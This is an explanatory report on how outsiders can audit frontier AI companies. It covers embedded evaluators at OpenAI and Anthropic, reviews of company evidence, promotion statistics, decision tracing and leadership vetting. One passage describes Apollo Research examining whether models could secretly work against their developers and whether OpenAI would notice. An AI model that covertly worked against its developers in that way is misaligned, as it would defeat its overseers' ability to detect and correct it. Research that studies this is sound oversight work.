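- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on a further assessment.
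- **Apollo Research**, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Transluce**, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI models, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
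- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI will provide some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unreleased models. On these narrow subjects, the access is at least as good as Brundage and colleagues would expect at AAL-2. But the agreements cover much less of the company than an AAL-2 audit would. None of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

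OpenAI also has more control over the evidence than Anthropic has with METR. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulties, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

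Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, which would be a particular obstacle to a review of safety culture. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning in order to meet a deadline. If the warning was never written down and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't report it. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

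#### The complaint and the reply

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and decide whom they speak to. It also criticises the company for offering each organisation different access and time. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest of its own, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

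The three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed over its rules on sensitive information made similar complaints. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, but they dispute its account. They may resent the company, but they also know how it deals with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, argued that OpenAI was treating auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks. Another, Mikita Balesni, described watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

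An OpenAI spokesperson responded in statements to NPR, which Pravda.ru relays in *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. The company pointed out that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and said it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also presented the agreements as fulfilling its promise in the White House accord, which is a separate and weaker commitment.

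The critics are right that these agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because short projects on agreed subjects, with staff the company has chosen, do not amount to employee-level access. OpenAI could still keep the pledge by expanding the programme, and Apollo has called its project an ambitious first step towards broader access. The four organisations will probably learn things about OpenAI's models that nobody outside the company knows, but they are much less likely to learn whether its leaders listen to safety staff.

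### The evaluators' own conditions

No standard binds the whole industry, as OpenAI says, but evaluators had stated what they wanted before either company announced its programme. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, published on 18 September, sets five conditions. The table gives a judgement of how far each company meets them, based on the reported terms.

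| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have no other significant business with the company | Largely met by METR, but not by Accenture | Largely met by METR; doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations bring different expertise and viewpoints | Partly met, since METR alone has the fullest access | Mostly met, with four organisations |
| Evaluators can be open about their methods, access and findings, and can speak directly to the board | Mostly met for METR's publications, but SecureBio needs permission to publish; no reported route to the board | Partly met, since Apollo can publish conclusions but not all its evidence; no reported route to the board |
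| Evaluators are safe from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | No reported guarantee | No reported guarantee |
| Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff | Nearly met for METR, except for model architecture | Not met |

Accenture fails the first condition because it also promotes Anthropic's products. An unfavourable report could upset a business partner and put off Accenture's own customers.

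Goodfire's position is less clear. thezvi thinks its work looks like a contract to help OpenAI improve its models, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, so it may value its independence. But anyone who might sell a company to OpenAI has a reason not to offend it. Individual evaluators can have conflicts too, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* bars any employee with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it.

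A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could retaliate without suing, by cutting off access to its models. METR, for example, uses free access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon in its research. The signatories ask for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report, but money alone would not restore METR's access if a company withdrew it.

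Some of the signatories run organisations that hope to do this work, so they benefit from asking for generous terms, but they can't always insist on them. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted six weeks at OpenAI without the right to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An evaluator that turned down such an offer would learn nothing, and the company could invite a less demanding evaluator instead.

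### Testing the company's own evidence

Evaluators with good access still have to check what a company gives them. Even METR's six researchers at Anthropic will often read surveys and reports that Anthropic's staff produced. For its review of an earlier risk report, METR (2025) used Anthropic's internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

A later review shows how to examine a staff survey. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, the danger that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would automate scientific research. The model was too capable for most of the relevant tests to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported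 that none of the participants thought it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) looked at how the company had reached that result. METR obtained the survey questions and found that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. The company also told staff in the survey that their responses would help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage lower estimates.

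Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR thought following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic's statement about "none of the participants" was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected the company to correct it.

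METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of the model. Even if the survey's conclusion was true, the survey alone would have given readers of Anthropic's report no good reason to believe it.

The survey was about a model's abilities, but a company could make the same mistakes in a survey about safety culture, and the results might be worse. Suppose a company asks 16 members of a safety team whether they could object to a release without harming their careers, and five say no. A manager then messages those five to ask what they meant, and all five change their answers. The company can now report that everyone feels free to object, although five people have just learned that an unwelcome answer leads to a conversation with a manager.

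A reviewer can guard against this by asking for the questionnaire, the original answers and a record of every later change. Whoever ran the survey should also explain how they chose the participants. Anthropic gave METR some of this information, but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A reviewer with employee-level access might be able to read the conversations or ask the five people directly.

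Readers also need to know whether the company could have blocked the review's publication. Anthropic could have vetoed this one but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. It had also let METR disclose from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whole companies rather than single models, had a similar weakness. Each company gave METR non-public information, such as how it used AI internally, and then approved what METR could disclose.

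### Hiring, promotion and leadership

The reported terms at Anthropic and OpenAI don't give evaluators a role in examining hiring, pay, promotion or the choice of leaders. The open letter doesn't ask for one either, though it asks for evaluators to assess companies' "oversight" and "operational" practices, words that could be read broadly.

Ordinary employees can't read their colleagues' appraisals or look up their pay, so employee-level access doesn't give reviewers this information. METR's researchers have roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, so they probably can't see it either. A company could meet all five of the evaluators' conditions and still keep its personnel files closed, because the fifth condition requires access only to what the company's own senior risk staff can see. BP refused to give the Baker Panel much the same records.

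An evaluator inside the company could still notice things that outsiders would miss. Suppose a safety researcher objects to a release. An evaluator who works in the same office may hear about the objection, read the reply and find out who made the decision. Months later, the evaluator may notice that the researcher has moved to a less important project. The move might be a punishment, or the researcher might have asked for it. To find out which, the evaluator would need to see the personnel records or talk to the researcher.

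At OpenAI, the closest thing to a review of decision-making is a second project that the company and Transluce hope to start in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce might learn how much weight OpenAI's leaders give to a worrying result, but not what happens to the careers of people who report one.

At AAL-3, auditors would have the authority to examine any decision, which could include a promotion. Below that level, they would have to ask for access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields do. An evaluator can do this only after asking for specific records and giving the company a chance to explain its refusal. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess at OpenAI,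 but its agreed subject is whether models might work against their developers, so the list is unlikely to include promotions.

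## How can a reviewer test whether hiring, pay and promotion reward safety?

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have no reported right to see personnel records, but they and other reviewers can still ask for them. They should ask for specific documents, because a company can answer a broad request vaguely. Large companies already keep most of the records below for ordinary hiring and appraisals.

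### Records to request

| Record | What it can show | How a company could dress it up |
|---|---|---|
| Interview scorecards, on which interviewers rate a candidate | Whether the company has turned down strong engineers because of their attitude to safety | Adding a safety rating that never changes a decision |
| Job ladders, which list what staff must do to reach each grade | Whether careful work counts towards a senior grade, and whether safety staff can rise as high as others | Adding a line about safety that promotion committees ignore |
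| Promotion cases, the written arguments for promoting someone | What the committee praised, and whether it treated a delayed launch as a failure | Writing the cases with outside readers in mind |
| Bonus criteria and scores | How much money depends on safety, and who decides | Giving nearly everyone full marks |
| Notes from exit interviews with people who are leaving | Complaints that several leavers made separately | Recording only bland reasons, such as a new opportunity |
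| Reporting lines, past and present | Who appraises safety staff, and whether that changed after a dispute | Redrawing the chart while the same people go on deciding |
| Staff numbers by team | Whether safety teams grow as fast as the rest of the company | Relabelling product or security staff as safety staff |
| Computing power by team, both requested and used | Whether safety teams get what they ask for when there isn't enough | Counting routine product tests as safety research |

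A reviewer can often test a rule by comparing it with the decisions people made under it. Suppose a job ladder requires senior engineers to improve safety. The reviewer can pick 30 recent promotion cases at random and count how many mention the candidate slowing something down or finding a serious problem. If none do, the requirement probably has little effect on promotions. INSAG's 1991 questions included a similar test.

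If a company announces that safety research gets 20% of its computing power, the reviewer has to find out what the 20% is a share of and which projects count as safety. The allocation also means less if the company can delay safety experiments to make room for a large training run. A record of the requests for computing power that managers turned down, with dates and reasons, may be more informative than the total.

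An outsider can read a company's job adverts without its help. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic had more than 600 vacancies in November 2026, including about 120 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 50 in security. These categories don't show how many of the researchers would work on safety, and security staff mostly protect the company's systems. But someone who saved the adverts every month and read the descriptions could see which teams the company was trying to expand.

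### Hiring for cultural fit

Anthropic interviews candidates about culture as well as technical skill. According to Fore, Axios reported that interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The conflict between safety and money in that question is real, because Anthropic has advertised base salaries of up to $850,000 for some software engineers and its shares could make many employees rich. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that such sums make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission.

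However, a candidate can easily give an insincere answer, and the question is now public. Some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for private coaching to get through Anthropic's hiring process, and a coach can easily supply the right reply. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. A reviewer would want to know whether that person got an offer. If Anthropic turns people down for answering honestly, it may hire people who are better at guessing what it wants to hear.

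The question also doesn't show whether an employee would object to a reckless decision by the company, because it only asks whether they would accept the consequences of a cautious one. People who join because they trust the leaders to be careful may be slower to notice when the leaders aren't, so hiring for commitment to the mission could weaken a company's ability to correct itself.

Scorecards would show whether the culture interview affects hiring. The reviewer could count how many of the people who passed the technical interviews in the past year failed on culture. If 300 people passed the technical stage and only two of them failed the culture interview, it hardly affects who works there. If 60 failed, the reviewer should read the interviewers' notes to see whether they rejected people for indifference to risk or for doubts about the company. Answers are harder to fake if the interviewer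 asks for a specific occasion when the candidate delayed or stopped a piece of work. The interviewer can then check the story with a former colleague.

### Pay that depends on safety

Anthropic's stock market listing has made its executives' pay public. Amodei received nearly $17.96 million for 2025, about three quarters of it in stock units and options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The stock units vest over time if Amodei stays, and they also depended on the listing going ahead. Financial Express reports the same two conditions for the stock units that the finance chief, Krishna Rao, received in 2026, and none of the terms it reports for either executive depends on safety.

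Shares give executives a reason to be careful as well as a reason to hurry, since they would lose value if one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster. But they could also fall if the company held a model back for a year, and an executive may consider that loss much more likely. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company by late November, so its executives now face in practice the question that its interviewers put to candidates.

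Microsoft has gone further, although its scheme covers protection against hackers and not the wider risks of AI. In May 2024, after a government review board made recommendations and the hacking group Midnight Blizzard broke into its systems, Microsoft (2024) announced that it was putting security "above all else". It promised to consider security in hiring decisions and to base part of senior leaders' pay on meeting security plans and milestones.

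That summer, Microsoft extended the policy to all employees. Security became a "core priority" in staff reviews, alongside diversity and inclusion and the company's expectations of managers, according to GeekWire. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says "Security is our No. 1 priority"* reported that it would directly affect promotions, pay rises and bonuses. But Microsoft did not say by how much, GeekWire noted, so outsiders can't tell whether a manager has ever refused someone a promotion over security.

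Most of what the company published afterwards describes activity. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) announced a new cybersecurity council and deputy security chiefs for every engineering division. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that 50,000 employees had taken part in its security academy. As at Boeing, attendance figures don't show what anyone learned. To find out whether Microsoft's performance reviews reward security, an outsider would need to see how the scores are distributed. If almost every employee meets the security requirement, it can't influence who gets a bigger bonus.

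The chief executive's pay is easier to check because Microsoft publishes the formula in its annual statement to shareholders. In the financial year that ended in June 2025, security counted for 10% of Satya Nadella's cash bonus, and the calculation runs as follows:

- Nadella's salary was $2.5 million and his target bonus was three times that, or $7.5 million.
- The security part was therefore worth $750,000 at target and could range from nothing to $1.5 million.
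- The board's independent members scored him at 140% of target, so he received about $1.05 million for security.
- His total pay was $96.5 million, as Windows Central reported, which makes the security part about 1%.

Most of the rest came from stock awards, whose size depended on four measures of revenue growth and on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. The next year his pay fell to $90.6 million, which *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business. The drop of about $6 million was four times the difference in his 2025 pay between the lowest and highest possible security scores.

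The board's reasons for the 140% include work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers and "quantifiable progress" in six areas, but the statement doesn't quantify that progress. Security was still Nadella's lowest score of the three categories the board judged this way, so the directors did not simply give him top marks.

By 2025 the wording had softened too. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) listed security as one of three core priorities, with quality and AI innovation, although it called security and quality "non-negotiable". But Microsoft left out security staff when it offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in late 2026, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. That suggests it wanted to keep them while cutting costs, although it also left out marketing and commercial staff.

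A larger safety bonus is not necessarily better, because it may reward the wrong kind of safety, as BP's did before Texas City. If the bonus depends on having few incidents, staff can earn it by not reporting them. A company could instead tie bonuses to things that are harder to fake by staying silent, such as completing the planned tests before a launch or fixing the problems that staff report.

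### Comparing promotion rates

Suppose an AI company employs 40 safety staff and 200 capability staff, who work to make its models more powerful. In one year it promotes 12 of the safety staff (30%) and 90 of the capability staff (45%). A critic could easily make a headline out of this gap of 15 percentage points.

Chance might explain the gap. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by luck, is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200), or about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus roughly two standard errors, or −31 to +1 points. The figures are compatible with safety staff having much worse prospects than their colleagues, or almost the same prospects. About four fifths of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the small number of safety staff, so data on more capability staff would narrow the interval only slightly.

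The two groups may also differ in grade. Junior staff often get promoted faster because there are more grades above them. The table splits the same 240 people by the grade they held at the start of the year.

| Grade | Safety staff promoted | Capability staff promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 6 of 10 (60%) | 75 of 125 (60%) |
| Senior | 6 of 30 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| All | 12 of 40 (30%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

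Within each grade, safety and capability staff have identical rates. The whole gap arises because three quarters of the safety staff are senior, compared with three eighths of the capability staff. With other numbers, splitting the figures by grade could reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the totals.

Adjusting for grade can hide a barrier to promotion, though. If the company never lets safety staff into its top grade, they will pile up in the grade below, and comparing them only with colleagues in that grade may hide the barrier. The reviewer should also check how many people from each group have reached the top grade. Adjusting for performance ratings can cause the same problem, because a manager who resents an objection can give the person who raised it a low rating. Comparing only people with equal ratings then removes part of that penalty from the results.

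Length of service also matters. If 10 of the 40 safety staff had joined too recently to qualify for promotion, the promotion rate among the rest would be 12 out of 30, or 40%. If all the capability staff had qualified, the gap would shrink to five percentage points. The reviewer should start from a list of everyone the company employed on the first day of the period, including people who later left. Otherwise, the figures can leave out the staff with the worst prospects.

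Pooling several years reduces the role of chance. If the same rates held for three years, the totals would be 36 out of 120 and 270 out of 600, and the interval would narrow to between −24 and −6. That interval is approximate, because many of the same people would appear in all three years and people who have just been promoted are seldom promoted again soon. Pooling also does not correct for differences in grade, so in the table's example it would only make a misleading gap look more certain.

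Even a perfect comparison would only show how the company treats people with safety jobs. It could promote many of them but pick only those who never delay a launch. To find out how the company treats people who put safety first when that is inconvenient, the reviewer has to track what happens to individuals.

### Decision tracing

Decision tracing means picking disputed decisions, identifying who took which side, and finding out what happened to their careers. It extends the NRC's case studies from the decision itself to the later careers of the people involved. A reviewer could carry it out in five steps:

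1. List every major launch from a fixed period that ended at least two years ago, and find those where someone raised a serious safety concern in writing. Study all of them or a random sample. The company should not choose.
2. Use messages, test reports and minutes from the time to identify who objected and who pressed ahead. Two people should do this separately, without knowing what happened to anyone's career.
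3. Match each person with two colleagues who took no part in the dispute but had the same grade, a similar job and similar length of service. Match on performance ratings from before the dispute only.
4. Follow everyone for two years. Record promotions, pay, bonuses, size of team, seats on committees, changes of project and departures.
5. Compare the objectors with their matches, and do the same for those who pressed ahead. Then read the files and talk to the people involved to look for other explanations.

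The reviewer compares objectors with matched colleagues because careers at AI companies change quickly for many reasons. If three objectors lost their teams in a reorganisation, and most of their matched colleagues lost theirs in it too, the objections probably weren't the cause.

Suppose a reviewer finds six disputed launches, in which 14 people objected and 11 pressed ahead. Two years later, three of the objectors (21%) and six of those who pressed ahead (55%) have been promoted, compared with 36% of matched colleagues of both groups. This is only weak evidence that the company rewards haste. If promotions had nothing to do with which side people took, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten.

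Individual cases are stronger evidence than the percentages. If a promotion committee wrote that an objector was "not a team player" and cited the disputed launch, that single file would be strong evidence that the objection counted against them. Another objector may have moved to a smaller project because they asked to. The reviewer should also consider whether each objection was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Judging it by how the launch turned out would introduce hindsight bias, counting a sensible warning as a mistake whenever the company got lucky.

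A reviewer will miss some objectors, because people who expect punishment tend to stay silent. Those who speak up may be stars whose jobs are safe anyway, so their careers could go well at a company where an ordinary engineer would suffer for saying the same thing. If a reviewer finds no disputed launches in two years at a company that releases a new model every few months, either everyone agreed each time or people kept their doubts out of writing. The reviewer would need interviews to find out which.

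*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests two audit tests that are the closest published equivalent to decision tracing. The first searches the minutes of the board and its risk committee for launches that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. The second looks for decisions that the company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed. Both would supply the list of disputes that decision tracing starts from, but neither tracks what happened to the people involved.

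### What internal auditors could check

Much of this requires files that a company will not give to outsiders, as BP refused to give them to the Baker Panel. Internal auditors might be able to read them instead. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as a team that checks how well a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. The team could attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff follow the safety framework or just tick boxes.

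Schuett found no sign that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit team at the time. Gomez and colleagues call such teams standard at listed companies, and Anthropic is now listed. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so an AI company could have a good internal audit team that never looks at a launch decision.

Gomez and colleagues propose different levels of access for different auditors. Auditors who examine model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would work in a "clean room" with no outside network connection and no way to export data. Generalist auditors would get read-only access to personnel and finance records through the company's ordinary systems. Gomez and colleagues don't suggest using these records to compare promotions, but auditors with this access could do so.

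An outside reviewer and an internal audit team could divide the work. The reviewer would write the rules in advance, including who counts as safety staff and how to select launches and matched colleagues. The internal auditors would extract the records, replace names with codes and run the comparison. The reviewer would receive the results and a list of missing files. To check the auditors' work, the reviewer could pick ten cases at random and watch the auditors go through the original records with the names covered.

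This resembles what Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing, in which an internal head of audit stays in charge and outside specialists do part of the work. The most sensitive material can stay with the internal team. Gomez and colleagues think co-sourcing offers the best balance of independence, expertise and security, but it needs clear rules about who is responsible for what. If the auditors can't see enough, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing.

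The main weakness is that internal auditors work for the company. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, whatever the organisation chart shows. A reviewer should therefore ask who sets the head of audit's pay and who can dismiss that person. Auditors who recently moved from a safety team may also check controls they helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. Outsourcing all the audit work avoids some of these problems, but the outside firm may also sell the company consulting services and may know less about how the company works.

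Tidy paperwork can also mislead internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures but left known software flaws unrepaired until hackers exploited them in 2017. Similarly, a promotion committee may follow a fair written procedure after a manager has already decided who will get the job. The auditors would need to interview people as well as read the forms.

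Reviewers would also have to choose how often to look. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual audit suitable for governance, because decision-making structures change fairly slowly. For sudden problems, such as a launch without the required safety approval, they suggest a rapid review of six to eight weeks. An annual audit would also suit promotions. A rapid review after a disputed launch could preserve the messages and names that a later tracing exercise would need.

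### Privacy law and small groups

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect personnel files. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful reason for sharing personal data and limits sharing to what is necessary for that purpose. Employees' consent is a weak legal basis because people who depend on the company for a salary may not feel free to refuse. California's privacy law also covers employees, and rules elsewhere vary. Replacing names with codes helps, but the records may still count as personal data if someone could work out who they describe.

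Privacy law seldom justifies refusing everything, however. A company can usually publish its job ladders and bonus criteria, which don't describe individuals, and total promotions for large groups. If it refuses to share more detailed records, the reviewer can ask which law applies to each item and whether removing some details would solve the problem. For the few cases that need a full file, the reviewer should ask the employee privately, because a request through a manager would show the company who is cooperating.

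Published totals can also reveal a small team's unpublished figures. In the example above, suppose the company reports that 102 of its 240 technical staff were promoted, and that 99 of the 232 outside the alignment team were. Anyone can subtract to find that three of the eight people on the alignment team were promoted. A reviewer has to check every published table against the others for this kind of leak.

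Combining three years of data for one team may not reach a minimum group size like the Baker Panel's, because the same eight people may be on the team in all three years. A trusted body could combine data on safety staff from several companies, but the result would describe the industry rather than any single company. Decision tracing will nearly always involve too few people for a public table, so the reviewer can publish a general finding, such as whether the files contained any promotion denied because of an objection, and give the details to the board.

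### Gaming

A company that knows how reviewers will measure it can improve the numbers without changing much else. It could move people who check adverts for fraud into the safety department just before the count, or give safety staff grander titles without more pay or authority. Reviewers can guard against this by using organisation charts that predate the announcement of the review. They should define safety staff by the work people did at that time, and check whether each promotion brought higher pay and authority over launch decisions.

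Staff may also stop putting objections in writing once they know someone will trace them. A sudden fall in written objections after the announcement would be a warning sign. The reviewer can then ask several people separately about the same launch, including whether anyone raised doubts on a call or in a corridor.

Publishing a target would make matters worse, because if reviewers praised companies for equal promotion rates, a company could reach equality by promoting its most agreeable safety staff. Publishing the method is safer, provided the reviewer keeps the choice of launches secret until the company has handed over the full list. The reviewer should also ask for several years of records from before the review, since a company can't go back and promote the people it passed over.

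## How can outsiders assess who is chosen to lead?

Promotion statistics are only useful with dozens of people, but a company has one chief executive and only a few senior safety posts, so a reviewer has to judge these appointments one at a time. Banking regulators have done this for years. In many countries, a bank needs a regulator's approval to fill its most senior posts, and the regulator first assesses the candidate's suitability with a "fit and proper" test.

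### Five criteria for bank directors

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Together with national regulators, it assesses their new board members against five criteria. The ECB (2018) says it judges each case individually, allowing for differences between banks and roles. The table lists the criteria and the main evidence for each, based on the ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021).

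| Criterion | What supervisors want to know | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Does the candidate understand banking, and have they managed anything comparable? | CV, qualifications, past posts, sometimes an interview |
| Reputation | Is there any reason to doubt their integrity? | Criminal records, court cases, past action by regulators, the candidate's own declaration |
| Conflicts of interest and independence of mind | Could money, family, business or politics sway them? Will they challenge colleagues? | Declarations of shares, loans and relationships; behaviour in earlier posts |
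| Time commitment | Do they have enough hours for the job? | A list of their other posts and the time each one takes |
| Collective suitability | Does the board as a whole have the skills it needs? | The bank's own assessment of its directors' strengths and gaps |

The ECB presumes that a chief executive has enough experience after ten recent years in banking or finance, much of it in senior management. A candidate with less experience can still be approved if the bank justifies the choice. To ensure directors have enough time for the role, EU law generally limits a director of a large bank to either one executive and two non-executive posts or four non-executive posts.

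A candidate with a conflict of interest may still be approved, but the bank has to show how it will manage the conflict, for example by keeping the director out of certain votes. A director with no financial stake may still lack independence of mind and defer to a forceful chief executive. This is hard to judge from a form, which is one reason the Dutch central bank sends psychologists into boardrooms.

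The guide also covers individual accountability. If a candidate helped run a bank that got into trouble, supervisors ask what that person knew and did. AI companies could use the same approach, since a senior researcher may have worked at two or three of them and taken part in several disputed launches.

### The British regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because committees had made many of the worst decisions and no individual was clearly responsible for them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority approve the most senior managers before they take up their roles, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulators can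 penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Firms must also obtain regulatory references from a candidate's employers over the previous six years. A reference must disclose any discipline for breaking the regulators' conduct rules, and the old employer must correct it if it later discovers serious misconduct, so a banker can't easily hide a bad record by changing firms. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) now gives employers four weeks to supply a reference.

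Firms have persuaded the government that vetting is too burdensome, even in an industry that has needed huge public rescues. The government and the regulators want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The changes so far are modest, but the FCA (2026) says a later phase, which needs legislation, would significantly reduce the number of posts that need advance approval. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes to shorten the regulators' three-month deadline for deciding applications.

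### Does vetting work?

Nobody knows how many bad appointments these tests prevent, because the weakest candidates may never apply. The evidence is better on what happens when doubts arise after an appointment. The ECB reassessed 17 bank managers in 2021 after learning new facts about them, according to Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers*. It removed none, but eight resigned before it finished. Some may have been leaving anyway, but a review can clearly have an effect without ending in a formal ban.

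Only five of the 17 cases began with a report from the bank. Supervisors learned of the other 12 in other ways, so a system that relied on companies to report problems with their own leaders would have missed most of the cases.

Approval in advance has also failed. In 2010, under an earlier British regime, the regulator accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. It relied on experienced deputies to make up for this. By 2013 the bank had a £1.5 billion capital shortfall, and Flowers told a parliamentary committee that it had assets of about £3 billion when the true figure was about £47 billion. The regulator had interviewed him, but an adequate interview doesn't show that a candidate is right for the job.

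The case of Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, is more encouraging because regulators penalised him personally. In 2016 he tried to identify the whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had recruited. Two years later the regulators fined him £642,430 but let him keep his job, which some people thought lenient.

Even a fairly good test will reject many suitable people if dangerous candidates are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 candidates would do serious harm, and a test catches half of them but fails 5% of the others. It would reject 10 dangerous candidates and 49 suitable ones. A bank that rejects a suitable candidate can usually find another, but far fewer people could run a frontier AI developer.

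### Who picks the leaders of AI companies

AI companies' leaders face no equivalent test, so an outsider has to start by finding out who can appoint and dismiss them. Anthropic has published the most about this recently because it listed its shares in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust was to elect one of five directors at first and three eventually. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned the trust's power, noting that stockholders could apparently overrule it and that nobody had published the details. The trust's governing agreement was still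 secret on 7 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed later that month, disclosed the main powers. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders share a single special vote worth 50.1% of the total in other shareholder decisions, including the election of the remaining directors.

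The trust only partly controls the seat that gives it a board majority. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust fills three seats by itself and the other shareholders fill three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

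Suppose the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei after a reckless launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss him themselves. They would need four votes on the board, and they could fill their own three seats with people who agreed with them. The fourth vote would have to come from the seventh director. If that person sided with Amodei, the trustees could do nothing about it without the committee's consent.

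The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over, say, whether to delay a model for more tests. Employees other than the founders own a large share of the company, so they could lose a lot from such a delay.

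But Amodei has less personal power than some of his rivals. Any four of the seven founders decide their joint vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes, so the other founders could outvote him. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left.

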